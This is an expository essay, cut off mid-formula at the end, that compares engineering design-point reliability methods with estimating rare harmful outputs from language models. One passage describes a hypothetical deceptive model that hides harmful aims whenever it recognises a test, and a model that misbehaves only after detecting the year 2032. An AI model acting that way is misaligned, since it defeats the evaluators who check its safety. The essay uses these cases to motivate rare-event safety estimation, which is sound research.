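# Design points and failure boundaries when inputs are token sequences

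## Estimating rare failures from a single point, and the same question for text

Structural reliability is the branch of engineering that estimates how likely a building, bridge or machine is to fail when its loads vary and nobody knows exactly how strong its materials are. Good design makes failure rare, so the probabilities are small, ranging from about 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁹ in the literature that Zuev (2015) surveys in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*. Since the 1970s, engineers have often estimated these probabilities from a single point, the *design point*, which is the most likely combination of conditions at which the structure only just fails.

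Researchers who study language models now have the same kind of problem. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and its developers want to know the probability of a harmful output, even if it is one in a billion. But text consists of discrete symbols, while the design point comes from problems with continuous quantities such as wind speed and steel strength. Whether there is a substitute for text depends on exactly what the engineers compute and why it works.

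### Why counting failures is too slow

Plain Monte Carlo sampling estimates a failure probability p by drawing N sets of conditions at random, running a computer model of the structure on each, and reporting the fraction that fail. The estimate is right on average, and its accuracy does not depend on the number of uncertain quantities. But for small p, its relative error is about 1/√(Np). Zuev calculates that estimating a probability of 10⁻⁴ to within 10% takes a million runs, each of which may be a lengthy structural calculation. At 10⁻⁹, the same accuracy takes a hundred billion runs.

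Dividing the space of conditions into a grid and adding up the failing cells is worse. A grid with n divisions for each of d quantities has nᵈ cells, and problems with d around 1,000 are not unusual. So engineers looked for a way to estimate the probability without waiting for failures to occur by chance.

### The design point and the estimates built on it

The method starts from a *limit-state function* g, a score that is positive when the structure is safe and zero or negative when it fails. The simplest example is resistance minus load. If X is the vector of uncertain quantities and f is their joint probability density, the failure probability is the integral of f over the region where g(X) ≤ 0. The boundary of that region, where g = 0, is the *limit-state surface*.

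Loads and strengths have different units and distributions, and they may depend on one another, so the engineer next transforms them into independent standard normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If the original quantities are independent and normal, the engineer subtracts the mean of each and divides by its standard deviation. Other cases need the more general Rosenblatt or Nataf transformations. The rest of the method relies on the density in the resulting *standard normal space*, which at a point z is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), where ‖z‖ is the distance from the origin. The density depends only on distance, not direction, so typical conditions lie around the origin and conditions farther away are less likely.

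The most likely point on the limit-state surface is therefore the nearest one, and an optimisation routine can look for it. In the formulation that Broccardo and Royset, in *Beyond the Design Point*, set out, the design point z* solves a constrained minimisation:

minimise ‖z‖² subject to g(z) = 0,

where g now takes the transformed variables. The distance ‖z*‖ is the *reliability index*, β. Abraham Hasofer and Niels Lind introduced it in this form in 1974, because earlier indices changed when an engineer rewrote the same failure condition in an equivalent way, and the distance to the surface does not.

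To turn the distance into a probability, the *first-order reliability method*, or FORM, replaces the limit-state surface by the flat plane that touches it at the design point. For a flat boundary the problem collapses to one dimension. OpenTURNS's *FORM*, a page in the documentation of an open-source library for uncertainty calculations, gives the reason: the standard distribution looks the same after any rotation, so the axes can be turned until one of them passes through the design point. Failure then means that a single standard normal variable exceeds β, and the probability is

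p ≈ Φ(−β),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An index of 2 corresponds to a failure probability of 2.3%, an index of 4 to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and an index of 6 to almost exactly 10⁻⁹.

Real boundaries curve. The *second-order reliability method*, SORM, keeps the design point and corrects for the curvature there. Turn the axes so that the design point lies on the last one. Close to it the boundary has the form zₙ = β + ½Σκᵢzᵢ², where the κᵢ are the principal curvatures, positive where the surface bends away from the origin. At a sideways offset that pushes the boundary out by an amount u, the chance of exceeding it is about Φ(−β)·exp(−βu) when β is large. Averaging that over the sideways variables, which are themselves standard normal, produces one factor for each curvature:

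p ≈ Φ(−β) ∏ (1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2).

If the surface bends away from the origin, the failure region is smaller and the factor is below 1. Bending towards the origin has the opposite effect. The reliability theorist Karl Breitung proved the formula in 1984 as an asymptotic result, meaning its relative error vanishes as β grows. OpenTURNS's *SORM* also lists a refinement by Hohenbichler, which replaces β inside the brackets with φ(β)/Φ(−β), where φ is the standard normal density.

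These methods are old but still in everyday use. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) calls FORM and SORM perhaps the most important results behind modern design codes. It adds that Φ(−β) is a fair estimate if the failure surface is differentiable and almost linear in standard normal space.

### A worked example with β = 4

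A two-variable problem shows how much each step contributes. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, discusses the limit-state function

g(u₁, u₂) = β²/2 − u₁u₂,

with u₁ and u₂ independent standard normals. Take β = 4. The structure fails when the product u₁u₂ reaches 8, which happens when both variables are large and positive or both are large and negative. The boundary is a hyperbola with two branches, and each branch has its own nearest point, at (2.83, 2.83) and at (−2.83, −2.83). Both lie at distance 4 from the origin, so there are two design points.

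An engineer who finds only one of the two design points and applies FORM gets Φ(−4), about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Adding the same amount for the other branch gives 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. This total is too high because each branch bends away from the origin, so a flat plane cuts off more space than the branch does. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the positive branch is v₁ = √(16 + v₂²), or roughly 4 + v₂²/8 near the design point, so the curvature κ is 1/4. SORM divides each FORM term by √(1 + βκ) = √2, which gives a total of 2·Φ(−4)/√2 = √2·Φ(−4), about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵.

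The exact probability is available for comparison. Gaunt (2021), in *The basic distributional theory for the product of zero mean correlated normal*, gives the density of a product of two normal variables, which for independent standard normals is K₀(|x|)/π, with K₀ a modified Bessel function. Integrating this density from 8 upwards gives 4.42 × 10⁻⁵. (Breitung's preprint prints the density itself, K₀(β²/2)/π, at the step where the integral belongs. At β = 4 that would be 4.66 × 10⁻⁵. The slip does no harm to his conclusion, because the density and the integral approach each other as β grows.)

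| Estimate for β = 4 | Value | Error against the exact value |
|---|---|---|
| FORM, one design point | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% too low |
| FORM, both design points | 6.33 × 10⁻⁵ | 43% too high |
| SORM, both design points | 4.48 × 10⁻⁵ | about 1% too high |
| SORM with Hohenbichler's refinement | 4.42 × 10⁻⁵ | under 0.1% |
| Exact | 4.42 × 10⁻⁵ | |

Plain sampling would need more than two million draws to get within 10% of this number, while the design-point calculation needs two points and the curvature at each. Using SORM at only one of the points would return half the true probability, and nothing in the calculation would show that the other point was missing. Breitung advises starting the search from several different places.

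### What the method uses

The accuracy in the last rows of the table depends on three things.

The design-point method relies in part on a distance that determines probability density. In standard normal space, density depends only on distance from the origin and falls as that distance grows. The failure point nearest the origin is therefore the most likely one, so a geometric search can find it.

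FORM and SORM also need a smooth boundary. FORM replaces the surface with a tangent plane, which requires a gradient at the design point, and SORM also requires second derivatives. The usual search for the design point follows the gradient of g too, so it relies on g falling steadily as conditions move towards the most likely failure. If g only recorded "safe" or "failed", the search would have no gradient to follow.

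Estimating failure probability from a single point also relies on a density that falls so fast that the neighbourhood of that point (or of a few points) dominates the integral. Moving from the origin to distance 1 lowers the normal density by 39%, while moving from distance 4 to distance 5 lowers it by 99%. Broccardo and Royset show that for a flat boundary at distance β, the average distance of failures in the direction of the design point is φ(β)/Φ(−β). For β = 4 this is 4.23, barely past the boundary. The density also falls steeply to the side. On the hyperbola of the example, two units to the side of the design point, it is less than 2% of its value at the design point. A local description of the surface is good enough because hardly any of the failure probability lies elsewhere. With very many variables, this concentration can break down even for ordinary continuous problems.

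These estimates depend less on the normal distribution than on the concentration of failure probability around one point. Large deviation theory, the branch of probability theory for exponentially small probabilities, also bases its estimates on the single most likely way for a rare event to happen. *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026), a study of power grids, shows that for normally distributed uncertainty, the theory's first-order formula coincides with FORM and its second-order formula has the same structure as SORM. When the uncertainty is a mixture of normal distributions, the geometry at the most likely failure point stays the same, and only the last step changes, becoming a sum over the mixture's components.

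### The same question for text

A language model works with *tokens*, units of text such as a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. They come from a finite list, the *vocabulary*, which often has tens of thousands of entries. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. Software can convert the logits into probabilities and draw the next token at random, or it can always take the token with the highest logit. The second method, called greedy or argmax decoding, always produces the same output from the same input.

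Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave the problem its current form and called it *low probability estimation*. The starting materials are a model, a formally specified distribution of inputs and some yes-or-no property of the output. The task is to estimate the probability that the property holds, even when that probability is too small to find by random sampling. In the version they studied, the input x is a token sequence drawn from a distribution D, the model M picks the token with the highest logit, and the property is that this token is a particular target t:

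p = Pr[M(x) = t] = Σ D(x), summed over all x in the failure set F.

The *failure set* F consists of every input on which the target token scores highest. "Failure" is a convention here, since the target may be harmless. Researchers use such a token in place of a harmful output so that they can test their estimates on small transformers (the standard architecture for language models) where they know the true probability. The probabilities of interest range from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹.

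For text, the token sequence replaces the uncertain conditions of the engineering problem, D replaces their density, and a sum replaces the integral. The sum is finite but has far too many terms to compute one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens.

Estimating a failure probability also requires specifying the input distribution D first. An engineer can take the distribution of wind loads from measurements, expert opinion or the literature. There is no comparable standard for prompts, so a researcher has to choose D, and the same model can have very different failure probabilities under different choices.

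The simplest reason to care about one-in-a-billion failures is that people send language models billions of queries a day. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out that a million daily queries, each with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, produce one harmful output a day on average. At two billion daily queries, a probability of 10⁻⁹ produces two. A small trial before release will miss such failures, so in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast them across up to three orders of magnitude more queries than a developer tests.

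A failure with negligible probability in testing may also become common in use if the distribution of inputs changes. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary testing before then, however extensive, would be unlikely to trigger the abnormal behavior.

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, makes a further argument about deliberate deception. A model with harmful aims might hide them whenever it recognises a test, but it would presumably misjudge the situation now and then. Testers might never see one of these mistakes, but the mistakes would still make catastrophic behaviour more likely than in an honest model. The difference should be large, so even an imprecise estimate could tell the two models apart. This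 argument is more speculative than the one from scale. It relies on assumptions about how a deceptive model would behave and on a reliable detector for catastrophic outputs, which, according to the same document, nobody yet knows how to build.

### Importance sampling and splitting

Two general techniques for rare events apply as readily to discrete sequences as to continuous variables, and neither needs a tangent plane or a curvature. Most proposals for text are versions of one of these two techniques.

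*Importance sampling* draws from a different distribution q, the *proposal*, under which failures are more common, and then corrects for having done so. Each failing sample counts with a weight equal to its true probability divided by its probability under the proposal:

p = Σ q(x) · [D(x)/q(x)] · 1_F(x),

where 1_F(x) is 1 for inputs in the failure set and 0 otherwise. The average of the weighted samples is an unbiased estimate of p, provided that q gives some probability to every failing input. The best possible proposal, as Angell and colleagues note, is the true distribution restricted to the failure set. Every sample would then fail and carry the same weight, p, and a single draw would settle the matter. Nobody can use it directly, since constructing it requires the answer. Practical work consists of finding something near enough to it that one can sample from.

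Engineers can use the design point to choose a proposal, a normal distribution centred there. In the β = 4 example, centring the proposal on (2.83, 2.83) makes a large share of the samples fail, so a modest number of them measures that branch of the hyperbola well. But the estimate settles near 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, half the true value. It is still formally unbiased, but the missing half would have to come from samples on the other branch, which turn up less than once in 10¹⁵ draws and have enormous weights when they do. The samples an engineer actually sees are consistent with one another, so they don't reveal the error. An equal mixture of two normal distributions, one centred at each design point, removes the problem, but only someone who knows that the other point exists can use it.

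*Splitting* takes a different route. It encloses the failure set in a series of larger and larger sets, F₁ ⊃ F₂ ⊃ … ⊃ Fₘ = F, and multiplies:

p = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁).

Zuev explains it with coins. Getting m heads in m flips has probability 1/2ᵐ, which is tiny for large m. Let Fₖ be the event that the first k flips are all heads. Each factor in the product is then 1/2, which a few flips are enough to estimate.

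For problems less simple than coins, the sets usually come from thresholds on a score. The algorithm draws a batch of samples, keeps the tenth that score closest to failure, and uses the score farthest from failure among these as the first threshold. It rebuilds the batch by making small random changes to the samples it kept, rejecting any change that falls back below the threshold, then repeats the process with a stricter threshold. A probability of 10⁻⁹ becomes a product of nine factors of one tenth. With 1,000 samples at each stage, the relative error is about 30% in the ideal case, for 9,000 evaluations in total. Plain sampling would need more than ten billion for the same error. In practice the error is somewhat larger, because the modified samples resemble the ones they came from. Engineers call their version subset simulation. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in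 Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply the same product formula to a language model.

Splitting does not need a smooth surface, but it does need a score that measures progress towards failure. If the score improves in a direction that leads away from the most likely failures, the samples go the wrong way. Splitting also needs a definition of a small change, which for a vector of loads is a small step in space, but for a sentence has to be chosen.

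### Random inputs and random outputs

In Wu and Hilton's problem all the randomness is in the input. The model is deterministic, so for any given input the failure either happens or does not. A different question arises when the prompt is fixed and the software draws each token of the response at random. The probability of a particular response is then a product of next-token probabilities, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes it:

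P(y₁, …, y_T | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) · P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) · … · P(y_T | prompt, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

For text, the failure set is a set of responses, such as all the harmful replies to one request, and the goal is to estimate its total probability.

Angell and colleagues found that models can look much safer when judged by one response per request than by many. They put 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick the model, to several models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B generated one response per request by taking the highest-logit token at each step, 1.6% of the responses were harmful. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. Qwen2.5-7B tied with Llama-3.1-8B at 1.6% under highest-logit decoding, but its figure after 10,000 samples was lower, at 64%.

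In deployment, both the prompt and the response are random, so the overall failure probability is the average, over prompts drawn from D, of the probability that the response fails. Researchers separate the two sources of randomness because each is hard enough to handle alone. For this reason, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) fixes the input and searches only for rare responses.

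The separation also affects whether we can compute importance weights. When the output is random, its distribution comes from the model, so anyone with access to the next-token probabilities can compute the exact probability of any response and use it to calculate an importance weight. If the input is random instead, the weights require the exact probability of each input sequence under D. We can compute this easily when D has a known formula, but we cannot compute it for real users' messages because we only have examples of them.

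Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply the engineers' set-up almost unchanged to random inputs. They use a fixed rule to turn a vector z of independent standard normal variables into a prompt. The model under test answers the prompt with highest-logit decoding, and a measure r scores the answer, for example by its length in tokens. Their limit-state function is g(z) = τ − r, where τ is a threshold, so failure is g ≤ 0, as it is for a bridge. They estimate the failure probability by subset simulation, without FORM or SORM, and present the results as controlled reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often failures occur in use. The rule assigns each position the nearest available token, which divides the space of z into flat-sided cells, one for each token sequence. Every z in a cell yields the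 same prompt and the same answer, so g has zero gradient inside the cell and can change only by a jump at the wall between cells.

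## The case that token sequences have no design point

On the strictest view, text has no design point, and looking for one is a mistake. Engineers' estimates rely on a distance, a smooth failure boundary and a concentration of failures around one point. On this view, token sequences do not generally have these properties. They do have a most likely failure, but knowing its probability barely narrows down the total probability of failure.

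### The most likely failing string

A set of token sequences of limited length is finite. Unless the failure set F is empty, some member of it therefore has the highest probability, though several may tie. This *most likely failing string*, x*, is the obvious counterpart of the design point. Two bounds always hold:

D(x*) ≤ p ≤ |F| · D(x*),

where |F| is the number of strings in the failure set. The total is at least the probability of the likeliest member, and at most what it would be if every member were equally likely. But |F| can be anything from 1 to the number of all possible sequences, so the upper bound is usually worthless.

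One example is a string of 20 tokens, each independently b with probability 0.1 and a with probability 0.9. A string with k b's has probability 0.1ᵏ · 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ, so the most likely string is all a's, and replacing an a with a b divides the probability by nine. This is about as favourable as a discrete problem can be, because a string's probability is determined by its *Hamming distance* from the all-a string, which is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ.

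The string of eight b's followed by twelve a's is a most likely failing string for each of these failure sets:

| Failure set | Probability of x* | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly that one string | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| b in each of the first eight places, anything after | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| At least eight b's, anywhere | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The last total is about 147,000 times the first. When any eight b's are enough to cause failure, 125,970 strings tie for most likely, and each accounts for less than 0.001% of the failure probability.

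Examining the strings around x* doesn't fix the estimate either. This would be the discrete counterpart of what engineers do when they estimate a probability from more than the distance alone: FORM assumes a flat surface at the design point, and SORM measures the curvature there. In both the second and third rows of the table, changing any of the eight b's to an a makes the string safe, and changing any of the twelve a's to a b leaves it failing. The two failure sets are identical within one token of x*, yet their probabilities differ by a factor of about 42,000. The sets first differ two changes away, where a b and an a trade places, and some of the failures as likely as x* are 16 changes away.

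In real models, the most likely sequence can also differ from the sequences that hold most of the probability. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, used an exact search to find the single most likely response to each of 1,000 prompts. For the base version of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, that response was empty for 70.7% of the prompts. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions further trained to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. In a translation model they tested, the empty translation was more often the most likely output as source sentences got longer, even though its own probability fell. They attribute this to the number of acceptable translations growing with length, which makes each one's share of the probability shrink faster than the empty translation's share.

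They also argue that better training would not fix this. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and a tiny fraction of the training examples are drawn from ten bad outputs. Once that fraction exceeds 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰, a perfectly trained model's most likely output is a bad one. If the fraction is one in a trillion, the bad outputs still turn up only once in a trillion samples. The same arithmetic applies inside a failure set. If a harmful reply has 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely wordings, plus one stock phrase that accounts for a trillionth of the harm, the stock phrase is x* even though it represents none of the other wordings.

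Yoshida and colleagues consider 100-word stories in which each word has an independent one-in-ten chance of a spelling mistake. The most likely stories contain no mistakes, while a typical one contains about ten. (The probability of an error-free story is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. The paper prints 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance that every word is wrong.) In information theory, the typical set is the collection of sequences that together hold nearly all the probability, though none is especially probable by itself. According to *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of text-generation methods, searches for the most likely sequence often return one outside this set.

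A single string can still dominate in some cases. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines the different ways of splitting one piece of text into tokens. The word "Tokens" has 52 possible splits in Llama 2's vocabulary, and the standard one has nearly all the probability. If the event of interest were "the model writes this word", the probability of x* alone would be almost equal to the probability of the event. But this depends on how the model distributes probability, so one has to check each case. For another word, "Hypnopaturist", the standard split had 0.04% of the probability and a different split had 99.48%.

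### No thin boundary

In a continuous problem, the limit-state surface has no thickness, and most points have a small neighbourhood entirely on their own side of it. For a string, the closest equivalent is the set of strings that differ from it in one token, which are called its neighbours here. The question is then how many safe neighbours a failing string has.

For binary strings the answer has been known since the 1960s, as an *edge-isoperimetric inequality*. Ellis, Keller and Lifshitz (2017), in *On a biased edge isoperimetric inequality for the discrete cube*, state it in the convenient form

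|∂F| ≥ |F| · log₂(2ⁿ/|F|),

where n is the length of the strings and ∂F is the set of neighbouring pairs with one string in F and one outside. If all 2ⁿ strings are equally likely, |F|/2ⁿ is the failure probability p. Dividing both sides by |F| then shows that a failing string has, on average, at least log₂(1/p) safe neighbours. For a failure probability of 2⁻³⁰, roughly one in a billion, that is at least 30.

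Only *subcubes* reach this minimum. A subcube fixes the tokens at certain positions and leaves the others free. A subcube of probability 2⁻³⁰ fixes 30 positions, and each of its members has exactly 30 safe neighbours, so every failing string is on the boundary. In other sets, failing strings have more safe neighbours on average. For example, if there are 100 fair binary positions and failure means at least 80 ones, the probability of failure is 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. About 76% of the failing strings have exactly 80 ones, and each of those has 80 safe neighbours. The average over all failing strings is 61, about twice the guaranteed minimum.

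Language models do not use binary vocabularies, but the inequality has a general version. Diskin and Samotij (2024), in *Isoperimetry in product graphs*, show that for a vocabulary of m tokens, with all strings equally likely, the average number of safe neighbours is at least

(m − 1) · log_m(1/p).

Their proof starts with a failing string drawn at random. Let kᵢ be the number of tokens that could stand at position i and still give a failure with the rest of the string unchanged. The string then has m − kᵢ safe neighbours at that position, which is at least (m − 1)(1 − log_m kᵢ). The average of log kᵢ is the conditional entropy of position i, which measures how uncertain its token remains to someone who knows all the others. By Han's inequality, these entropies sum to at most the entropy of the whole string, which is log |F|. Summing the safe neighbours over all positions then gives the bound.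 A small failure set therefore cannot allow every token at every position, and wherever it excludes a token, that token makes the string safe.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and p = 10⁻⁹, the bound guarantees about 96,000 safe neighbours for the average failing string. A ten-token string has about 500,000 neighbours, so the guaranteed share is 19%, but for a prompt of 1,000 tokens it is only 0.19%. The inequality therefore allows a long failing prompt to still fail after nearly any change of a single token, though it rules out the average failing string being far from every safe one.

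The assumption of equal probabilities can be relaxed for binary strings. Ellis and colleagues also give a version in which one token has probability q and the other 1 − q. If adding more of the token with probability q never turns a failure into a success, then a failing string, drawn according to its probability, has on average at least log(1/p)/log(1/q) safe neighbours. For "at least eight b's" in the 20-position example, this bound is 3.4, and the exact average is 6.8.

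Continuous failures also lie mostly just past their boundary, so crowding against the boundary does not by itself defeat the engineers' method. But with continuous inputs, an engineer can keep reducing the step size until the surface looks flat. A gradient is the limit of the change in g divided by the step size as the step shrinks to zero, and a tangent plane is what the surface approaches in that limit. The smallest step between strings is one whole token, so there is no limit to take and no tangent plane for FORM to use. Curvature describes how the surface departs from its tangent plane, so the κᵢ in the SORM formula are undefined too.

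### Turning tokens into normal variables

Tokens can be transformed into standard normal variables, as engineers do with loads and strengths. One can order the vocabulary and divide the real line into one interval per token, so that each interval has the same probability under the standard normal distribution as its token. A standard normal draw then picks each token with exactly the right probability. The Rosenblatt transformation handles dependence between tokens by dividing the line at each position according to the token probabilities given the earlier tokens. For a model's output, these are its next-token probabilities.

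The transformed problem has the correct failure probability, but its distances depend on the arbitrary order of the tokens. For example, a single position might have three possible tokens, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, where only the last causes failure. If the intervals follow that order, the failing token occupies everything above 1.28. The reliability index is then 1.28, and FORM gives Φ(−1.28) = 0.1, which is correct. If only the order changes, to 0.3, 0.1, 0.6, the failing token occupies the interval from −0.52 to −0.25. The index drops to 0.25, and FORM gives 0.4. Of the six possible orders, four give an index of 1.28 and two give 0.25. If the probabilities were instead 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45, with the failing token in the middle, its interval would contain the origin, so the index would be 0 and FORM would give 0.5.

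For a single position, the method can be made to work by ordering the tokens so that all the failing ones are at one end. But anyone who can do this already knows which tokens fail and can simply add up their probabilities. For longer strings there may be no such order, since a token that causes failure in one context can be harmless in another. Existing orders, such as alphabetical order or order of frequency, have nothing to do with failure.

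A vocabulary of two tokens avoids the ordering problem, because swapping them only reflects the line, so the 20-position example can show what else goes wrong. On each position's line, b occupies the part above 1.28 and a occupies the rest, including the origin. The nearest failing point has eight coordinates equal to 1.28 and twelve equal to 0, so its distance is 1.28 × √8, or 3.62. All three failure sets in the table have this distance and therefore the same FORM estimate, 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. The estimate is about three times too low for "at least eight b's", 14,000 times too high for "b in each of the first eight places", and 51,000 times too high for the single string. These errors arise because the failure regions have corners at their nearest points, and the plane that FORM uses approximates a corner poorly in eight dimensions.

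Finding the nearest point is also a problem, because g is flat inside each cell, as in the set-up of Eshra and colleagues. Pystra's *Theoretical Background*, in the documentation for a Python reliability analysis library, gives the direction of the design point as the gradient of g divided by its length, and assumes that the gradient exists. Inside a cell the gradient and its length are both zero, so the formula leaves the direction undefined.

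Other software has the same requirement. According to Dakota's *Reliability Methods*, the documentation for a Sandia National Laboratories package, all of the package's local reliability methods are gradient-based, including every search for a design point. AGI's *Most Probable Point Concept*, a help page from an aerospace software company, says that such methods support only responses that vary smoothly with the design variables. The page also warns that transforming to normal variables may "significantly distort the g-function", but this applies to continuous problems. With tokens, g has no shape until the transformation creates one.

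### Failures that come without a score

The discussion so far has assumed that there is a function g to transform. For a bridge, g is resistance minus load. But many language model failures are only observed as a yes or a no. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* gives the example of an AI agent that issues a combination of commands and deletes important data. We can tell whether the data was deleted, but it is unclear how close a harmless run came to deleting it.

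There are several ways to supply the missing score, but according to the paper, each has a problem. The simplest is to let g take one value for failure and another for safety. This satisfies the definition of a limit-state function, but it can't guide a search because all safe inputs get the same value.

A much better score is the probability that the sequence will end in failure, given the tokens so far. It rises as failure gets nearer and is informative long before anything has gone wrong. Computing it exactly requires averaging over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations is multiplied by the vocabulary size at each step. Worse, before the first token this score is the failure probability itself, so computing it would already solve the problem it was supposed to help with.

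Training a model to predict the score from examples instead is difficult when failures are rare, because ordinary sampling will produce almost none to train on. To replace g, the learned score would also need a threshold that correctly separates failures from safe sequences across the whole space, including the parts that no example covers, and it would have to rank the safe sequences usefully.

The paper keeps the yes-or-no definition of failure and guides its estimator with a separate signal, which need only correlate with failure. This is a reasonable way to search, but it still leaves token sequences without a design point. The signal's level sets are not the boundary of the failure set, and there is no particular reason to expect the point where the signal first crosses some value to be a likely failure.

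This objection is weaker than the others because it depends on which failure one studies. In Wu and Hilton's problem, failure means that a particular target token has the highest logit. The highest logit among the other tokens minus the target's logit is negative exactly when failure occurs, so this difference is a limit-state function g in the engineers' sense. A threshold on response length also gives such a function. In both cases g varies by degrees from one string to another, but it is defined only on strings, so the earlier arguments about boundaries and transformations still apply.

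### How hard it is to find the most likely string

Someone might still want x*, perhaps as a starting point for importance sampling. But finding a model's most likely sequence is, in general, *NP-hard*. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem, meaning one whose running time grows only as a power of the problem's size, would yield efficient methods for thousands of other problems that have resisted every attempt to find one. One of these is *satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true.

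The proof in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) builds a sequence model from such a formula. The model first generates m random bits, which assign values to the formula's m variables. If the assignment makes the formula true, the model stops. Otherwise it adds one of two extra symbols, each with probability one half, and then stops. Every satisfying assignment therefore produces a sequence with probability 2⁻ᵐ, while each of the other sequences has half that probability. Anyone who could find the most likely sequence could tell whether the formula is satisfiable by checking that sequence for an extra symbol. Yet each next-token probability in this model is easy to compute.

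The construction was made to study constrained writing, such as verse with a fixed number of syllables, but it applies even more directly to the design point. Let "failure" mean that the model stops immediately after the m bits. Finding a most likely failing string is then NP-hard. The total failure probability is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵐ, and computing it exactly is *#P-hard*, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any such formula. Every failing string has the same probability, 2⁻ᵐ, however many there are, so even someone given x* without having to compute it would learn only that the failure set is not empty.

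Older results show that the difficulty of finding the most likely string depends on the type of model. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) compares several. For a deterministic probabilistic automaton, which summarises everything it has read in one of a fixed number of states, a shortest-path algorithm finds the most likely string efficiently. For recurrent neural networks, a predecessor of the transformer, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. If the network assigns total probability 1 to finite strings and the search covers only strings of reasonable length, the problem becomes NP-complete (NP-hard, but with answers that are easy to check). No efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best string either, unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently. Pachet and Roy attribute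 the difference to memory. An automaton's state is a bounded summary of the past, so an algorithm can work through the states one position at a time, whereas a general language model may depend on the entire prefix.

The difficulty persists even when the text is fixed and only its division into tokens can vary. Geh and colleagues proved that finding the most likely division is NP-complete and that computing the total probability over all divisions is #P-hard.

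When the randomness is in the input, the difficulty lies instead in finding a string in F. Finding the most likely string under D may be trivial, for example when the tokens are independent. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied the problem of deciding whether a given transformer encoder, a transformer that reads a sequence and classifies it, accepts any input. For the idealised encoders that theorists usually study, this problem is undecidable. Limiting the input length makes it decidable but still NP-complete or harder, depending on how the limit is written down. The fixed-precision arithmetic of real computers also makes it decidable, but not tractable. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) shows that finding a token sequence that brings a transformer's loss on a given task to a required level is NP-hard.

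These theorems concern the worst case, and a particular model may be much easier. Yoshida and colleagues found exact answers for a model with seven billion parameters. Adding a token can never raise a sequence's probability, so their search can abandon any prefix that is already less likely than the best complete response found so far. This works well when some short response, such as the empty one, is fairly likely. When they required a specific length, the best responses were less likely and the search could discard fewer prefixes, so they used smaller models and stopped at 12 tokens.

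This search does worst when failures are rare. To be sure of finding x*, it has to follow every prefix that is more likely than x* and might still lead to failure. There can be up to 1/D(x*) such prefixes at each length, where D is now the distribution of responses. Since D(x*) is at most p, this upper bound is at least 1/p, the average number of samples plain Monte Carlo needs to find one failure.

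## The reply that design points already fail in continuous spaces

Many of the problems that token sequences pose for design points also arise with continuous variables, once there are hundreds of them. Structural engineers have argued about this for more than twenty years, and some have concluded that the design point is of little use for estimating failure in large, nonlinear systems. If they are right, much of the trouble with text comes from high dimension and the shape of the failure region, and less of it comes from discreteness than people assume.

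### Distance in 512 dimensions

With 512 independent standard normal variables, the density is highest at the origin, but almost no samples fall near it, because the volume of a thin shell at radius r grows as r⁵¹¹. A sample's squared distance from the origin is a sum of 512 squared normals, with mean 512 and standard deviation 32. The distance is therefore about √512, or 22.6, and 95% of samples lie between 21.2 and 24.0. The chance that a sample lands within 6 of the origin is less than 10⁻¹⁹³, so a design point at distance 6 is unlike any sample that would be drawn in practice.

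Nor does its distance determine the failure probability. If the failure region is a half-space, with a flat boundary at distance 6, its probability is Φ(−6), about 10⁻⁹. If the structure instead fails everywhere outside a ball of radius 6, failure is practically certain. The nearest failure is 6 away in both cases, so FORM gives 10⁻⁹ for both. (SORM at least breaks down visibly. The ball's surface bends towards the origin with curvature 1/6 in all 511 sideways directions, so every factor 1 + βκ is zero and the formula divides by zero.)

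The ball is an extreme case, since every point on its surface is a design point. But a slight bend around a single design point is enough to cause large errors. Suppose failure begins at

z₅₁₂ = 6 + ½κ(z₁² + … + z₅₁₁²),

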